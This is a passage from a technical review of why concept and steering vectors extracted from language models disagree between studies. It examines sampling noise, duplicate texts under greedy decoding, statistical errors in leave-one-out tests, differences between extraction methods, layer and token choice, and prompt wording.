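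The corrected value is uncertain, especially when the self-agreements are low. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the observed cosine becomes an error of 0.5 after correction. Collecting more texts is better than relying on a large correction. Neither removes systematic differences between pipelines, such as different prompt formats around each story.

The correction also fails if the two pipelines use the same texts, because their errors are then not independent. An odd sentence pushes both vectors in a similar direction and raises their cosine. In Bhandari and Wade's comparison of precisions, all versions of a model read the same texts, so the cosines between their vectors need no correction for the choice of texts. Sharing the texts makes the comparison more sensitive to precision. Bhandari and Wade also repeated the whole procedure five times with fresh pairs, and the cosine between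 16-bit vectors from two repetitions would measure self-agreement.

In Jeong's comparison of model families, the models only read fixed passages, so running one model again with a different random seed would give RDMs that correlate at 1, apart from tiny numerical differences. Yet he describes the correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between the RDMs of five families (all except Gemma-3 1B) as unusually high even for repeated runs of one model with different seeds. Because all the models read the same passages, peculiarities of those passages may also have raised the correlations between models.

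### What counts as an independent run

Self-agreement is easy to overestimate when samples share texts, because they also share errors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from small subsets of text pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and the study concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector. However, the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Even if the texts contained no trace of the concept, a vector from 150 of those pairs would have an expected cosine of about √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 with the reference.

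The noise formula can be adapted to this design. The expected cosine between a subset of *n* pairs and the full set of *M* pairs is

√((*S* + *N*/*M*)/(*S* + *N*/*n*)).

With *n* = 150 and *M* = 500, a cosine of 0.95 implies that *N*/*S* is about 24. Vectors from two separate samples of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of 0.86 with each other, and reaching 0.95 would take about 460 pairs in each sample. A dataset well above the reported threshold would need fewer pairs.

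Resampling only one side of the contrast similarly measures only part of the noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, with the concept texts held fixed, the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of random contrast texts. The variance therefore approaches zero as *n* grows, however few concept texts there are. A researcher who draws new neutral texts but keeps the same three passages about fear will miss the variation that comes from the choice of those passages.

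Changing the random seed may test even less. In the study of preferences, ten fits to the same data with different seeds had an average cosine of 0.9999 after full training, compared with 0.372 for fits to separate groups of users. Changing the seed only tested whether the fitting procedure had converged. The choice of sampling unit matters in the same way for the speech model, because two recordings by one speaker share a voice. When *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* computed the vectors from all ten speakers, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared speakers.

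### Temperature, seeds, number of samples and length

Generated texts add another source of variation, because the decoding settings affect which texts a model writes. At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible next token. The decoder divides these scores by a number called the temperature, then converts them into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). Some decoders also use a top-p limit, which removes the least likely tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues generated their stories at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, so the decoder drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability.

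A higher temperature usually makes the stories more varied, which increases the noise per text. It also changes the population of stories being sampled, so it may change *v* itself. A vector from greedy stories reflects the model's most predictable way of writing about fear, which may differ from its average way. More samples reduce the noise in each estimate of *v*, but they don't remove any difference between the true vectors at different temperatures.

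The seed sets the starting point of the random number generator. Different seeds give different draws at temperatures above 0, but the seed has no effect under greedy decoding. A fixed seed helps others reproduce a set of stories if their software and hardware behave the same way. To measure self-agreement, a researcher should instead use new seeds for the second run.

A length limit can change the vector by cutting a story off before the emotion develops. It can also change where the pipeline takes the activation. Jeong took activations from the midpoint of each generated story, so for a story that reaches the limit, the activation comes from token 128 if the limit is 256 tokens and from token 50 if it is 100.

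In his second study, Jeong compared two generation-based pipelines that differed in eight settings, including greedy versus random decoding, 256 versus 100 tokens, and ten samples versus one. The rank correlation between their RDMs was only 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. He concludes that such settings matter more than the choice between reading and generating, although he didn't test them individually.

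A pipeline with one sample may be too noisy for this comparison. If the noise were as large as in the eight-story experiment, with *N*/*S* = 10.6, the self-agreement would be 0.09 for one story and 0.49 for ten. A one-story pipeline and a ten-story pipeline with the same true vector would have an expected cosine of only √(0.09 × 0.49) ≈ 0.2. Jeong's noise level may be different, and a cosine can't be converted into a correlation between RDMs. But without each pipeline's self-agreement, correlations near zero could reflect too few samples as easily as an effect of the other seven settings.

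### Duplicates under greedy decoding

If a model answers the same prompt ten times under greedy decoding, it should write the same text each time, and averaging ten identical activations is no more precise than using one. In the noise formula, *n* must therefore be the number of distinct, independent texts.

This may apply to the vectors in both of Jeong's studies. In the first, Jeong rotated five prompt templates over ten stories per emotion, at temperature 0. In the second, Jeong describes the same pipeline as using five templates with ten generations each, for 50 samples per emotion, again with greedy decoding. If nothing else in the prompts varied, either procedure would produce only five distinct texts per emotion. With *N*/*S* = 10.6, five texts give a self-agreement of 0.32, whereas 50 independent texts would give 0.83. A standard error calculated as if all 50 texts were independent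 would be too small by a factor of √10 (about 3.2).

In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always give identical texts, because computers round the results of calculations. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding 4 and 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. The order of addition on a graphics card can depend on how many requests it processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how this can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, after which the rest of the text may be quite different.

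*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems in several run configurations, always with greedy decoding. Outputs differed between configurations for over 90 per cent of the problems in the 16-bit format bf16, and for 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

Switching between two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, can change the text a model generates, even with greedy decoding. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that the two formats gave different outputs for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts in six models, including Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3.

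They examined TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, more closely. Its outputs differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of these, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in bf16 at the point where the texts diverged. Some of the diverging outputs also differed in length by up to 236 tokens, which would move the midpoint of a text by up to 118 tokens. Two laboratories can therefore follow the same greedy pipeline and extract vectors from different stories. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits can also change the stories.

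These accidental differences are a poor substitute for independent samples, because two such texts are identical up to the first near-tie, and many prompts may never produce one. Du and colleagues also found that, with deterministic software settings and a fixed format, repeated runs were identical bit for bit. Jeong ran his first study's experiments on a single graphics card, so his repeated prompts probably produced duplicates. Anyone with the saved texts could check this by counting the distinct ones. For new experiments, the simplest solution is to sample stories at a temperature above 0 and record the seed for each.

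### A false replicate: the leave-one-out test

The first of Jeong's studies reports that generation-based extraction separates emotions better than comprehension-based extraction, with a Cohen's d of −107.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. The value is so extreme because of how Jeong formed the groups.

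For SmolLM2, he measured separation by the average cosine between the vectors of different emotions, so lower means better separation. He then recalculated the average, leaving out one text at a time. This gave ten values for generation, with a mean of 0.337, and three for comprehension, with a mean of 0.653. The standard deviation was 0.003 in both groups. Dividing the difference of −0.316 by 0.003 gives about −105, which matches the reported value apart from rounding.

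Each of the ten values uses nine of the same ten stories, and any two values share eight, so they are not independent measurements. For a simple mean, leaving out one of *n* texts moves the result by 1/(*n* − 1) of that text's distance from the mean. The standard deviation of the ten values is therefore a ninth of the standard deviation between individual stories. With more stories, it would shrink further and d would grow, even if the two methods stayed the same.

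The reported p-value has the same problem. Jeong used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values and counts how many ways of assigning the ranks to the groups would give an equally extreme result. Groups of ten and three allow 286 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/286 = 0.007, exactly the value he reports. Any two groups of this size that don't overlap give this result, however small the gap between them. The test also assumes independent values. Five independent runs of each method would satisfy that assumption and could reach a similar p-value of 2/252 = 0.008.

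Leave-one-out values can still provide a standard error through the jackknife, a method that corrects for their overlap:

SE = √( ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · Σ(θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)² ),

where θ₍ᵢ₎ is the result without text *i* and θ̄ is the mean of these results. This equals the standard deviation of the leave-one-out values multiplied by (*n* − 1)/√*n*. The factor is 2.85 for ten texts and 1.15 for three, which gives standard errors of about 0.009 for generation and 0.003 for comprehension. If the ten stories were really five pairs of duplicates, the standard error for generation rises to about 0.013. The difference of 0.316 is still more than 20 times its standard error, although three passages are too few for a reliable estimate. The low average cosine is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which stories happened to be in the sample.

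But a low average cosine may not mean good separation, because noise lowers it too. Independent errors make the vectors longer without making them more alike, so two emotions can look well separated only because their vectors are imprecise. Jeong's figures contain a sign of this. Leaving out one of the ten stories reduced the average cosine for generation from 0.357 to 0.337. Leaving out one of the three passages reduced the average for comprehension only from 0.665 to 0.653, although it removed a much larger share of the data.

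The jackknife can also correct for this bias, using *n*θ̂ − (*n* − 1)θ̄, where θ̂ is the result from all *n* texts and θ̄ is the average of the leave-one-out results. This gives 10 × 0.357 − 9 × 0.337 = 0.537 for generation and 3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.653 = 0.689 for comprehension, which halves the difference between them. Fitting the noise formula to the same figures gives about 0.77 for generation and 0.69 for comprehension with unlimited texts, which would reverse the order. Both calculations extrapolate a long way from very few texts, and they assume that Jeong computed the full and leave-one-out averages from the same texts in the same way.

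Jeong also found a lower average cosine for generation in all seven models and versions in which he compared the methods, so a peculiarity of SmolLM2 is an unlikely explanation. Noise is still a possible one, because it could lower the cosine in every model. The speech study's design would help to test this by computing the vector for fear from one half of the stories and the vector for joy from the other, then measuring how far their cosine falls below the cosine between the two halves' vectors for fear.

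## Differences in extraction method

Adding texts makes vectors from two extraction methods agree only if both methods would give the same direction with unlimited texts. They often wouldn't, because a difference of means, a principal component and a classifier's weights depend on different properties of the activations. Vectors extracted from the same texts by different methods can therefore be more than 40 degrees apart.

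### The formulas

The difference of means is *v* = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation over texts with the concept and μ₋ the mean over texts without it. Researchers who have no matched contrast texts often subtract the mean over the whole dataset instead, a variant described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). This shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. If a share *p* of the texts has the concept, the overall mean is *p*μ₊ + (1 − *p*)μ₋, and subtracting it from μ₊ leaves (1 − *p*)*v*.

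Studies of many concepts usually contrast each concept with the others. For *K* concepts, the vector for concept *k* is its mean activation μₖ minus the mean of the other *K* − 1. Subtracting the mean of all *K* instead gives the same direction, with the length multiplied by (*K* − 1)/*K*. But the direction can differ between studies that use different lists of concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted a mean over 171 emotions, and Jeong's second study subtracted a mean over 21.

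Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and the result depends on how the researcher centres them first. Suppose the texts come in pairs, with an activation difference *d*ᵢ in pair *i*. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which leaves *d*ᵢ/2 and −*d*ᵢ/2, and finds the unit vector *v* that maximises the sum of (*d*ᵢ·*v*)². The other applies PCA to the differences *d*ᵢ. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs, which here is the difference of means.

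If two pairs have differences (4, 3) and (4, −3), the mean difference is (4, 0). The midpoint version gives (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means, because the squared differences sum to 4² + 4² = 32 along the first axis and 3² + 3² = 18 along the second. The other version subtracts (4, 0) first, which leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so it gives (0, 1), at a right angle to the difference of means. The midpoint version also gives (0, 1) when the differences vary enough relative to their mean, as with (2, 3) and (2, −3). In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used PCA on centred pairs to obtain the vectors they injected into a model.

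PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component *v*, because activations vary equally along *v* and −*v*. *EasySteer* reverses *v* if texts with the concept have a lower average projection onto it than texts without the concept. For a *v* of length 1, the gap between these averages is the dot product of *v* with the difference of means, so after this step the cosine between the two vectors can't be negative. Three of the ten cosines that Venkatesh and Kurapath report between a principal component and a difference of means are negative, so they can't have applied this rule to the same pairs. Unless they fixed the signs in another way, only the absolute values of their cosines, from 0.08 to 0.54, are informative. Their component describes the variance of the activations rather than of the paired differences, so it may mostly reflect differences in topic between prompts.

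The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a concept vector. In logistic regression, a common type of probe, the probability that a text with activation *a* has the concept is 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*))), and training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to fit the labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has an explicit formula for the weights, *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group.

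### Patterns and filters

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the mean difference between texts with and without the concept is (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The inverse of Σ is then proportional to the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), so LDA gives the direction (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the difference of means is 1/√(1 + 0.81) = 0.74, so the two methods give directions 42 degrees apart even when both are applied correctly to the same data.

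The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. But it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of it. The gap between the group means stays at 1, while the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. For normally distributed activations, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

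Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the first kind of vector a pattern and the second a filter. A pattern describes how a signal appears in the measurements, and a filter describes how to combine the measurements to recover the signal. They studied brain recordings, where a filter can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up only noise, so a surgeon who relied on the filter to locate a brain function could be misled. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into a pattern. In the example, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which has the same direction as the difference of means.

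The gap between pattern and filter depends on the noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates how the filter turns away from the fixed pattern as the noise becomes more correlated. In its two-coordinate example, a correlation of ρ gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + ρ²) between pattern and filter, which is 1 without correlation and 0.89 at ρ = 0.5. The cosine can't fall below 0.71 if the two variances are equal. Activations in a real model vary much more along some directions than others, so the cosine can be lower. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, it can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), or 0.20 for κ = 100.

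For steering, the pattern is usually better because adding it changes an activation the way the concept does. Adding the filter, (1, −0.9), would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't do. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested both kinds of vector on simulated activations with a known concept direction. The pattern recovered that direction, while the filter deviated from it because it also compensated for noise.

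A linear classifier can be much better than the difference of means at detecting a concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows a case where activations with and without the target behaviour overlap considerably along the difference-of-means direction, but a linear classifier separates them relatively well. Overlap along that direction is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a linear representation of the concept.

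A probe's direction also depends on regularisation, the penalty that keeps its weights small. LDA needs some form of regularisation when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because Σ then has no inverse. A common form adds a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. In the example, this changes the direction to (1 + λ, −0.9), and its cosine with the difference of means rises from 0.74 at λ = 0 to 0.91 at λ = 1 and 0.996 at λ = 9. A heavily regularised probe can thus be almost the same vector as a difference of means. A paper that reports only "a linear probe" therefore leaves out a setting that can matter as much as the choice of method.

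### Comparisons of methods on the same data

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) extracted concept vectors with several methods and compared them with the difference of means. They also trained a model to report when someone had injected a difference-of-means vector into its activations, then tested it with the other types of vector, all scaled to a similar length.

| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Injections reported |
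|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians, which outliers affect less than means | 0.937 | 96% |
| Difference between the centres of two clusters (k-means) | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Support vector machine, another linear classifier | 0.799 | 89% |
| Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
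| LDA | 0.241 | 9% |

The methods based on typical activations agree closely, but the four that fit weights to labels range from 0.241 to 0.856. Differences in regularisation could explain much of this range. The last column shows that vectors for the same concepts can have very different effects. In contrast, Venkatesh and Kurapath found nearly equal classifier scores for texts steered with different vectors. Training on one type of vector had probably made this model unusually sensitive to direction.

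Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) directly test the distinction between patterns and filters in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They trained 150 logistic probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to distinguish the activations that led to a correct answer from those that didn't.

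The probe weights had an average cosine of only 0.30 with the corresponding patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the patterns had a cosine of 0.99 with the differences of means. Refitted probes had weights with cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 with each other, so instability explains little of the difference between weights and patterns. Correcting Llama's 0.30 for instability, as in the previous section, raises it only to 0.33. If one study publishes probe weights and another a difference of means, a researcher with the activations can therefore convert the weights into a pattern before comparing the two.

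Such a conversion requires both vectors to use the same scale. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their probes on standardised activations, in which each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying these probes' weights to ordinary activations requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. Without this step, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 would have ten times the weight it should, relative to one with a standard deviation of 1.

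Two vectors can disagree even if both are differences of means. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two ways of constructing the contrast, which it calls contrastive and synthetic. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Agreement was high only in the largest model, but size may not be the reason, because the vectors came from layer 15 in that model and layers 3 and 9 in the other two.

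The same study also obtained vectors by optimisation, adjusting each one step by step until adding it produced the desired output. These vectors had cosines within 0.04 of zero with both differences of means in all three models, although their steering effects were comparable. Since many directions can have the same effect, a low cosine between an optimised vector and a difference of means is weak evidence that either one is wrong.

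### What the subtracted reference does

The reference is meant to remove the component that activations share regardless of the text. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) estimates this component by averaging over 100 assorted words. A different set of words or texts would give a somewhat different estimate, which can change the sign of a cosine.

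In the invented model, a change of reference turned fear and joy from mildly alike into exact opposites. Intermediate references give intermediate results. Suppose the mean activations for two concepts are (3, 1) and (3, −1). For a reference of (*r*, 0), which contains more of their common component as *r* grows from 0 to 3, their cosine is

((3 − *r*)² − 1)/((3 − *r*)² + 1).

This is 0.8 for the origin (*r* = 0), 0 for *r* = 2, −0.6 for *r* = 2.5 and −1 for the common mean (*r* = 3).

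In Jeong's first study, no pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine after he subtracted the mean over neutral stories. The calculation below uses his published averages to roughly estimate how this would have changed if he had subtracted the mean over all emotions instead. Jeong does not report this estimate himself.

Jeong scaled his vectors to length 1. If *n* such vectors have an average pairwise cosine of *c̄*, their mean *m* has a squared length of

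*q* = (1 + (*n* − 1)*c̄*)/*n*.

The vectors' average dot product with *m* is also *q*. If two emotions' vectors both have this dot product with *m*, subtracting *m* changes their cosine from *c* to (*c* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). In SmolLM2, the 20 emotions had an average cosine of 0.357, so *q* is 0.389. Under this formula, the cosine between happy and sad would fall from 0.322 to about −0.11. In the base version of Mistral 7B, loving and hostile had a cosine of 0.182. If this figure comes from the generation-based vectors, whose average cosine was 0.439, it would fall to about −0.53.

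The absence of negative cosines is therefore probably a result of the reference and doesn't show that small models lack opposed emotions. But a negative cosine after centring would be weak evidence of opposition, because subtracting the mean of 20 such vectors brings the average pair to roughly −1/19, or −0.05. Comparing opposite emotions with other pairs is more informative. In SmolLM2, happy and sad were only slightly less similar than the average pair (0.322 against 0.357). In Mistral, loving and hostile were much less similar than average. These figures suggest some opposition in Mistral and little in SmolLM2, but they cover only one pair in each model, and the Mistral pair was the most clearly separated that Jeong found. Jeong allows that the emotions may be weakly arranged by pleasantness.

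Mehrafarin and Konstas subtracted only part of the reference. For each question, they took the mean of the activations that led to a correct answer and subtracted half the mean of those that didn't. If the means were (3, 1) and (3, −1), this would give (1.5, 1.5), 45 degrees away from the full difference, (0, 2). Before the model answered, they rotated its activation towards the vector. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 46 per cent without rotation. With rotation, it was 80 per cent with nothing subtracted, 85 per cent with half and 83 per cent with three-quarters, so the amount subtracted changed accuracy only modestly. However, they built these vectors using the known answers to the same questions, so the accuracies don't measure how well the vectors would work on new questions.

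### Choosing the layer

Some pipelines take vectors from a fixed depth, such as the middle layer, while others search for the layer with the best result. Jeong chose the middle layer for his first study after testing four of the 24 layers in SmolLM2. The average cosine between emotions was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. On this measure, two pipelines that differed only in layer could give very different results for the same model. The values at layers 12 and 18 are close, though, and testing four layers in one model isn't enough to show that the middle is best in every model.

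Choosing the layer with the best result overstates how well the concepts separate. Suppose 32 layers separate the concepts equally well, and each measurement has an independent random error. The lowest of the 32 average cosines would then be about two standard errors below the true value. With four layers, the expected gap would be about one standard error. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller. But it still favours models with more layers, and it favours pipelines that search for the best layer over those that use a fixed depth.

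The advantage can also arise when both pipelines use the same layer. The 0.357 from Jeong's sweep is also the figure he reports for generation-based vectors in SmolLM2, so he apparently chose the layer using one of the two extraction methods he later compared.

In his second study, Jeong subtracted the mean over all 21 emotions at each layer, then selected the layer with the lowest average cosine. This rule can't reliably identify the layer with the best separation. For *n* vectors scaled to length 1, with sum *s*, the average pairwise cosine is

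(|*s*|² − *n*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

The average cosine is lowest when *s* = 0, where it equals −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.05 for 21 emotions. Vectors centred on their own mean add up to zero. If they all have the same length at some layer, they still add up to zero after scaling, so the average cosine takes this lowest value whether the emotions differ greatly at that layer or hardly at all. The rule therefore tends to select layers where the centred vectors have similar lengths.

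A best-layer rule can also lead to comparing two models at different layers. For Mistral 7B, Jeong's rule selected layer 13 in both the base and the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-3 1B, which has 26 layers, it selected layer 9 in the base version and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned one. The low correlation between the two Gemma RDMs (0.190) could therefore reflect the instruction tuning, the change of layer, or both. Computing both RDMs at layer 9 would separate the two effects.

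Researchers can choose a layer using half of the texts and compare the vectors using the other half, applying the same selection rule to every pipeline. How well the vectors classify new texts is a better criterion than the average cosine. Reporting results for all layers avoids the choice and shows whether a conclusion holds at only one layer.

### Checking that two programs read the same layer

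Two studies may also number their layers differently. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, labels each block's output with the block's number, starting from 0. The standard Hugging Face library returns a list of activations that begins with the token embeddings, so the output of block 11 is entry 12. A researcher who takes entry 11 instead will compare neighbouring layers.

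Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with both libraries. After he shifted the index by one, the two sets of vectors had an average cosine of 0.999998 (minimum 0.999997), and their RDMs correlated at 0.99999. Software is therefore an unlikely source of disagreement when the positions match. The check covered one layer of one model, so it is worth repeating for other models. It needs only a few texts, and an index error should clearly lower the cosine.

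### Choosing the token position

The activation at the last token reflects what the model has read so far, but also the last token itself and the prediction of the next one. If the frightening passages end with an exclamation mark and the neutral ones with a full stop, the difference of means includes the difference in punctuation. Averaging over all tokens reduces the influence of any single token, but includes tokens from before the concept appears. If the emotion is present only in the second half of each text, the average contains half as much of it, so the vector is shorter and more sensitive to noise.

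There are also two ways to average activations. One can average over the tokens in each text and then over the texts, or pool the tokens from all texts and average once. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) pools them, which gives longer texts more weight. For example, if a text of 300 tokens has a mean activation of (1, 0) and one of 100 tokens has (0, 1), averaging by text gives (0.5, 0.5) and pooling gives (0.75, 0.25), with a cosine of 0.89 between them. The two methods agree if all texts have the same number of tokens.

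The best token position can depend on the layer, so a comparison of positions at one layer may not hold at another. A transformer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones layer by layer, so at an early layer the last token may contain little about a word that came before it. Wybitul and colleagues were interested in early layers, so they replaced the last token in Lindsey's method with an average over the word's tokens.

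## Differences in prompt wording and source texts

Changing the prompt made some steering vectors almost perpendicular in one experiment but hardly changed them in another. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, and the cosine similarities between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Scherbakov and colleagues put the same stories into five prompt formats and obtained vectors they call almost identical.

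"Prompt" can mean the wording of an instruction, the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's), or the texts that express the concept. These can vary separately, and the two experiments varied different ones.

### Seven prompt types for the same questions

Braun and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. In the dataset on short-sighted choices, for example, one question is whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each dataset and prompt type, they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 questions. They then tested the vector on 500 other questions, always in the same plain format.

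The prompt types differ in which of three components they include: an answer, such as A or B, already filled in at the end; an instruction at the start that encourages or discourages the behaviour; and five worked examples that do the same. Of the eight possible combinations, only seven are usable, because a bare question with none of these components would give the same text on both sides of the contrast.

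Braun and colleagues took the activation at the answer token if the answer was filled in, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer. The cosines were 0.32 to 0.44 between prompt types without a filled-in answer and 0.25 to 0.86 between types with one. The lowest cosine overall, 0.07, must therefore come from a pair in which only one type had the answer filled in. Braun and colleagues suggest that this happens because choosing an answer requires different computations from predicting the token after it.

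Sampling noise can't explain such low values. Vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine above 0.99 with each other when each came from 200 to 500 samples. That figure may be too high if the vectors shared some samples. But even the slow-converging dataset in the earlier calculation, with *N*/*S* = 24, would give a cosine of 0.91 between vectors from two separate sets of 250 pairs.

The reading position can't be the whole explanation either. All three types without a filled-in answer share a reading position, yet their cosines reach only 0.44. These types also differ in what separates the two sides of the contrast. When only the answer is filled in, both sides have the same question and differ in the answer. Call the resulting vector *a*. When there is only an instruction, the sides differ in the instruction, which gives another vector, *i*. With both, the result is *a* + *i* if the effects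 simply add up. If *a* and *i* are perpendicular, the cosine between *a* and *a* + *i* is

|*a*|/√(|*a*|² + |*i*|²).

Among the types with a filled-in answer, the three that also had an instruction, examples or both had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with one another. The value of 0.25 must therefore involve the type with the answer alone. For a cosine of 0.25, the formula gives an added part about 3.9 times as long as *a*, which alone would have a cosine of 0.97 with the combined vector. But no pair of types exceeded 0.86, so moving the reading position by one token probably changed the vectors as well. This calculation is rough because the effects may not be perpendicular or additive, but it suggests that both the reading position and the content of the contrast matter.

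### Five formats for the same stories

Scherbakov and colleagues kept the stories fixed and varied the prompt format. In one format, the prompt contained only the story. In another, an introduction named the concept, its opposite, the language and the genre, and briefly described the contrast. The other formats were chats in which the story was the user's message, the assistant's reply to a request for a short story, or the assistant's reply to a request with the same details as the introduction. The table gives the mean cosines over all 1,036 concept pairs for Qwen3-8B at layer 24.

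| Change of format | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Bare story → story with introduction | 0.972 |
| Bare story → reply to a general request | 0.962 |
| Bare story → user's message | 0.949 |
| Story with introduction → reply to a request with the same details | 0.964 |
| Bare story → reply to a request with those details | 0.918 |

The first row shows the effect of wording without a chat template. The fourth row comes close to isolating the effect of the template, because the wording changes only slightly, from introducing a story to requesting one. Each change rotates the average vector by about 15 degrees. Together they give a cosine of 0.918, or 23 degrees. If the two rotations were in unrelated directions, the combined cosine would be 0.972 × 0.964 = 0.937, so the effects seem to reinforce each other a little.

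"Almost identical" therefore somewhat overstates the similarity. The vectors all come from the same 1,000 stories per pole, so the choice of stories adds no noise to these comparisons, and the 23 degrees are a real effect of the format. Still, changing the format typically had a much smaller effect here than changing the prompt type did in the experiment with questions.

The main reason is probably that the added text was the same for both poles. If an introduction shifts the mean activations of both poles equally, the subtraction removes the shift. The vector changes only if the introduction has a different effect on how the model processes each kind of story. In the experiment with questions, however, the instruction encouraged the behaviour on one side and discouraged it on the other, so the subtraction left that difference in the vector.

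Averaging probably helped too. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over all story tokens after the first 50, which dilutes any effect that is strongest just after the introduction. Most of the text before each of these tokens is usually story. Braun and colleagues took a single token, and in the types without a filled-in answer, the model had read only the prompt by that point. However, averaging wouldn't remove an effect that is the same at every token.

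The two studies also differ in model, relative layer depth and concepts, so comparing them can't show which explanation matters most. Two more runs on the same stories would help. The first would take only the last token in each of the five formats, to test the effect of averaging. The second would put an encouraging instruction before the stories with the concept and a discouraging one before their opposites. If the cosines dropped only in the second run, cancellation would be the better explanation.

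The finding that the chat template has little effect applies only when the model reads fixed texts. If the model writes the texts itself, the template can also change what it writes. Jeong compared two generation-based pipelines, one with the template and one without, but they also differed in seven other settings, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

### One instruction is a sample of one

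Vectors from prompts with instructions look especially stable. In Braun's follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets when the prompt had an instruction and no filled-in answer. When the prompt had only a filled-in answer, most datasets needed around 150 pairs to reach that level. Braun attributes the faster convergence to the instructions and examples, which make the individual activation differences agree more closely.

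However, the average may converge quickly because the instructions don't change between questions. Braun wrote encouraging and discouraging instructions for each dataset, and apparently the same text preceded every question. Each of the 250 activation differences would then contain the effect of the same two instructions, and a different wording might give a different vector.

The noise formula for texts also applies to wordings. Suppose two pairs of instructions ask for the same behaviour in different words, and their vectors, each extracted using many questions, have a cosine of 0.5. This value is invented, since Braun didn't compare instructions that differed only in wording. More questions won't raise it, but averaging over five pairs of instructions would give a self-agreement of 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83, and 19 pairs would give 0.95. A study that relies on a single instruction should measure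 the agreement between wordings before it attributes a difference from another study to the model or the method.

### Why steering success varies between datasets

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured how much increasing the steering strength changed the gap between the model's scores for each question's two answers. In several datasets, steering shifted this gap the wrong way for almost half of the questions. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, so they concluded that its success depends mostly on the dataset.

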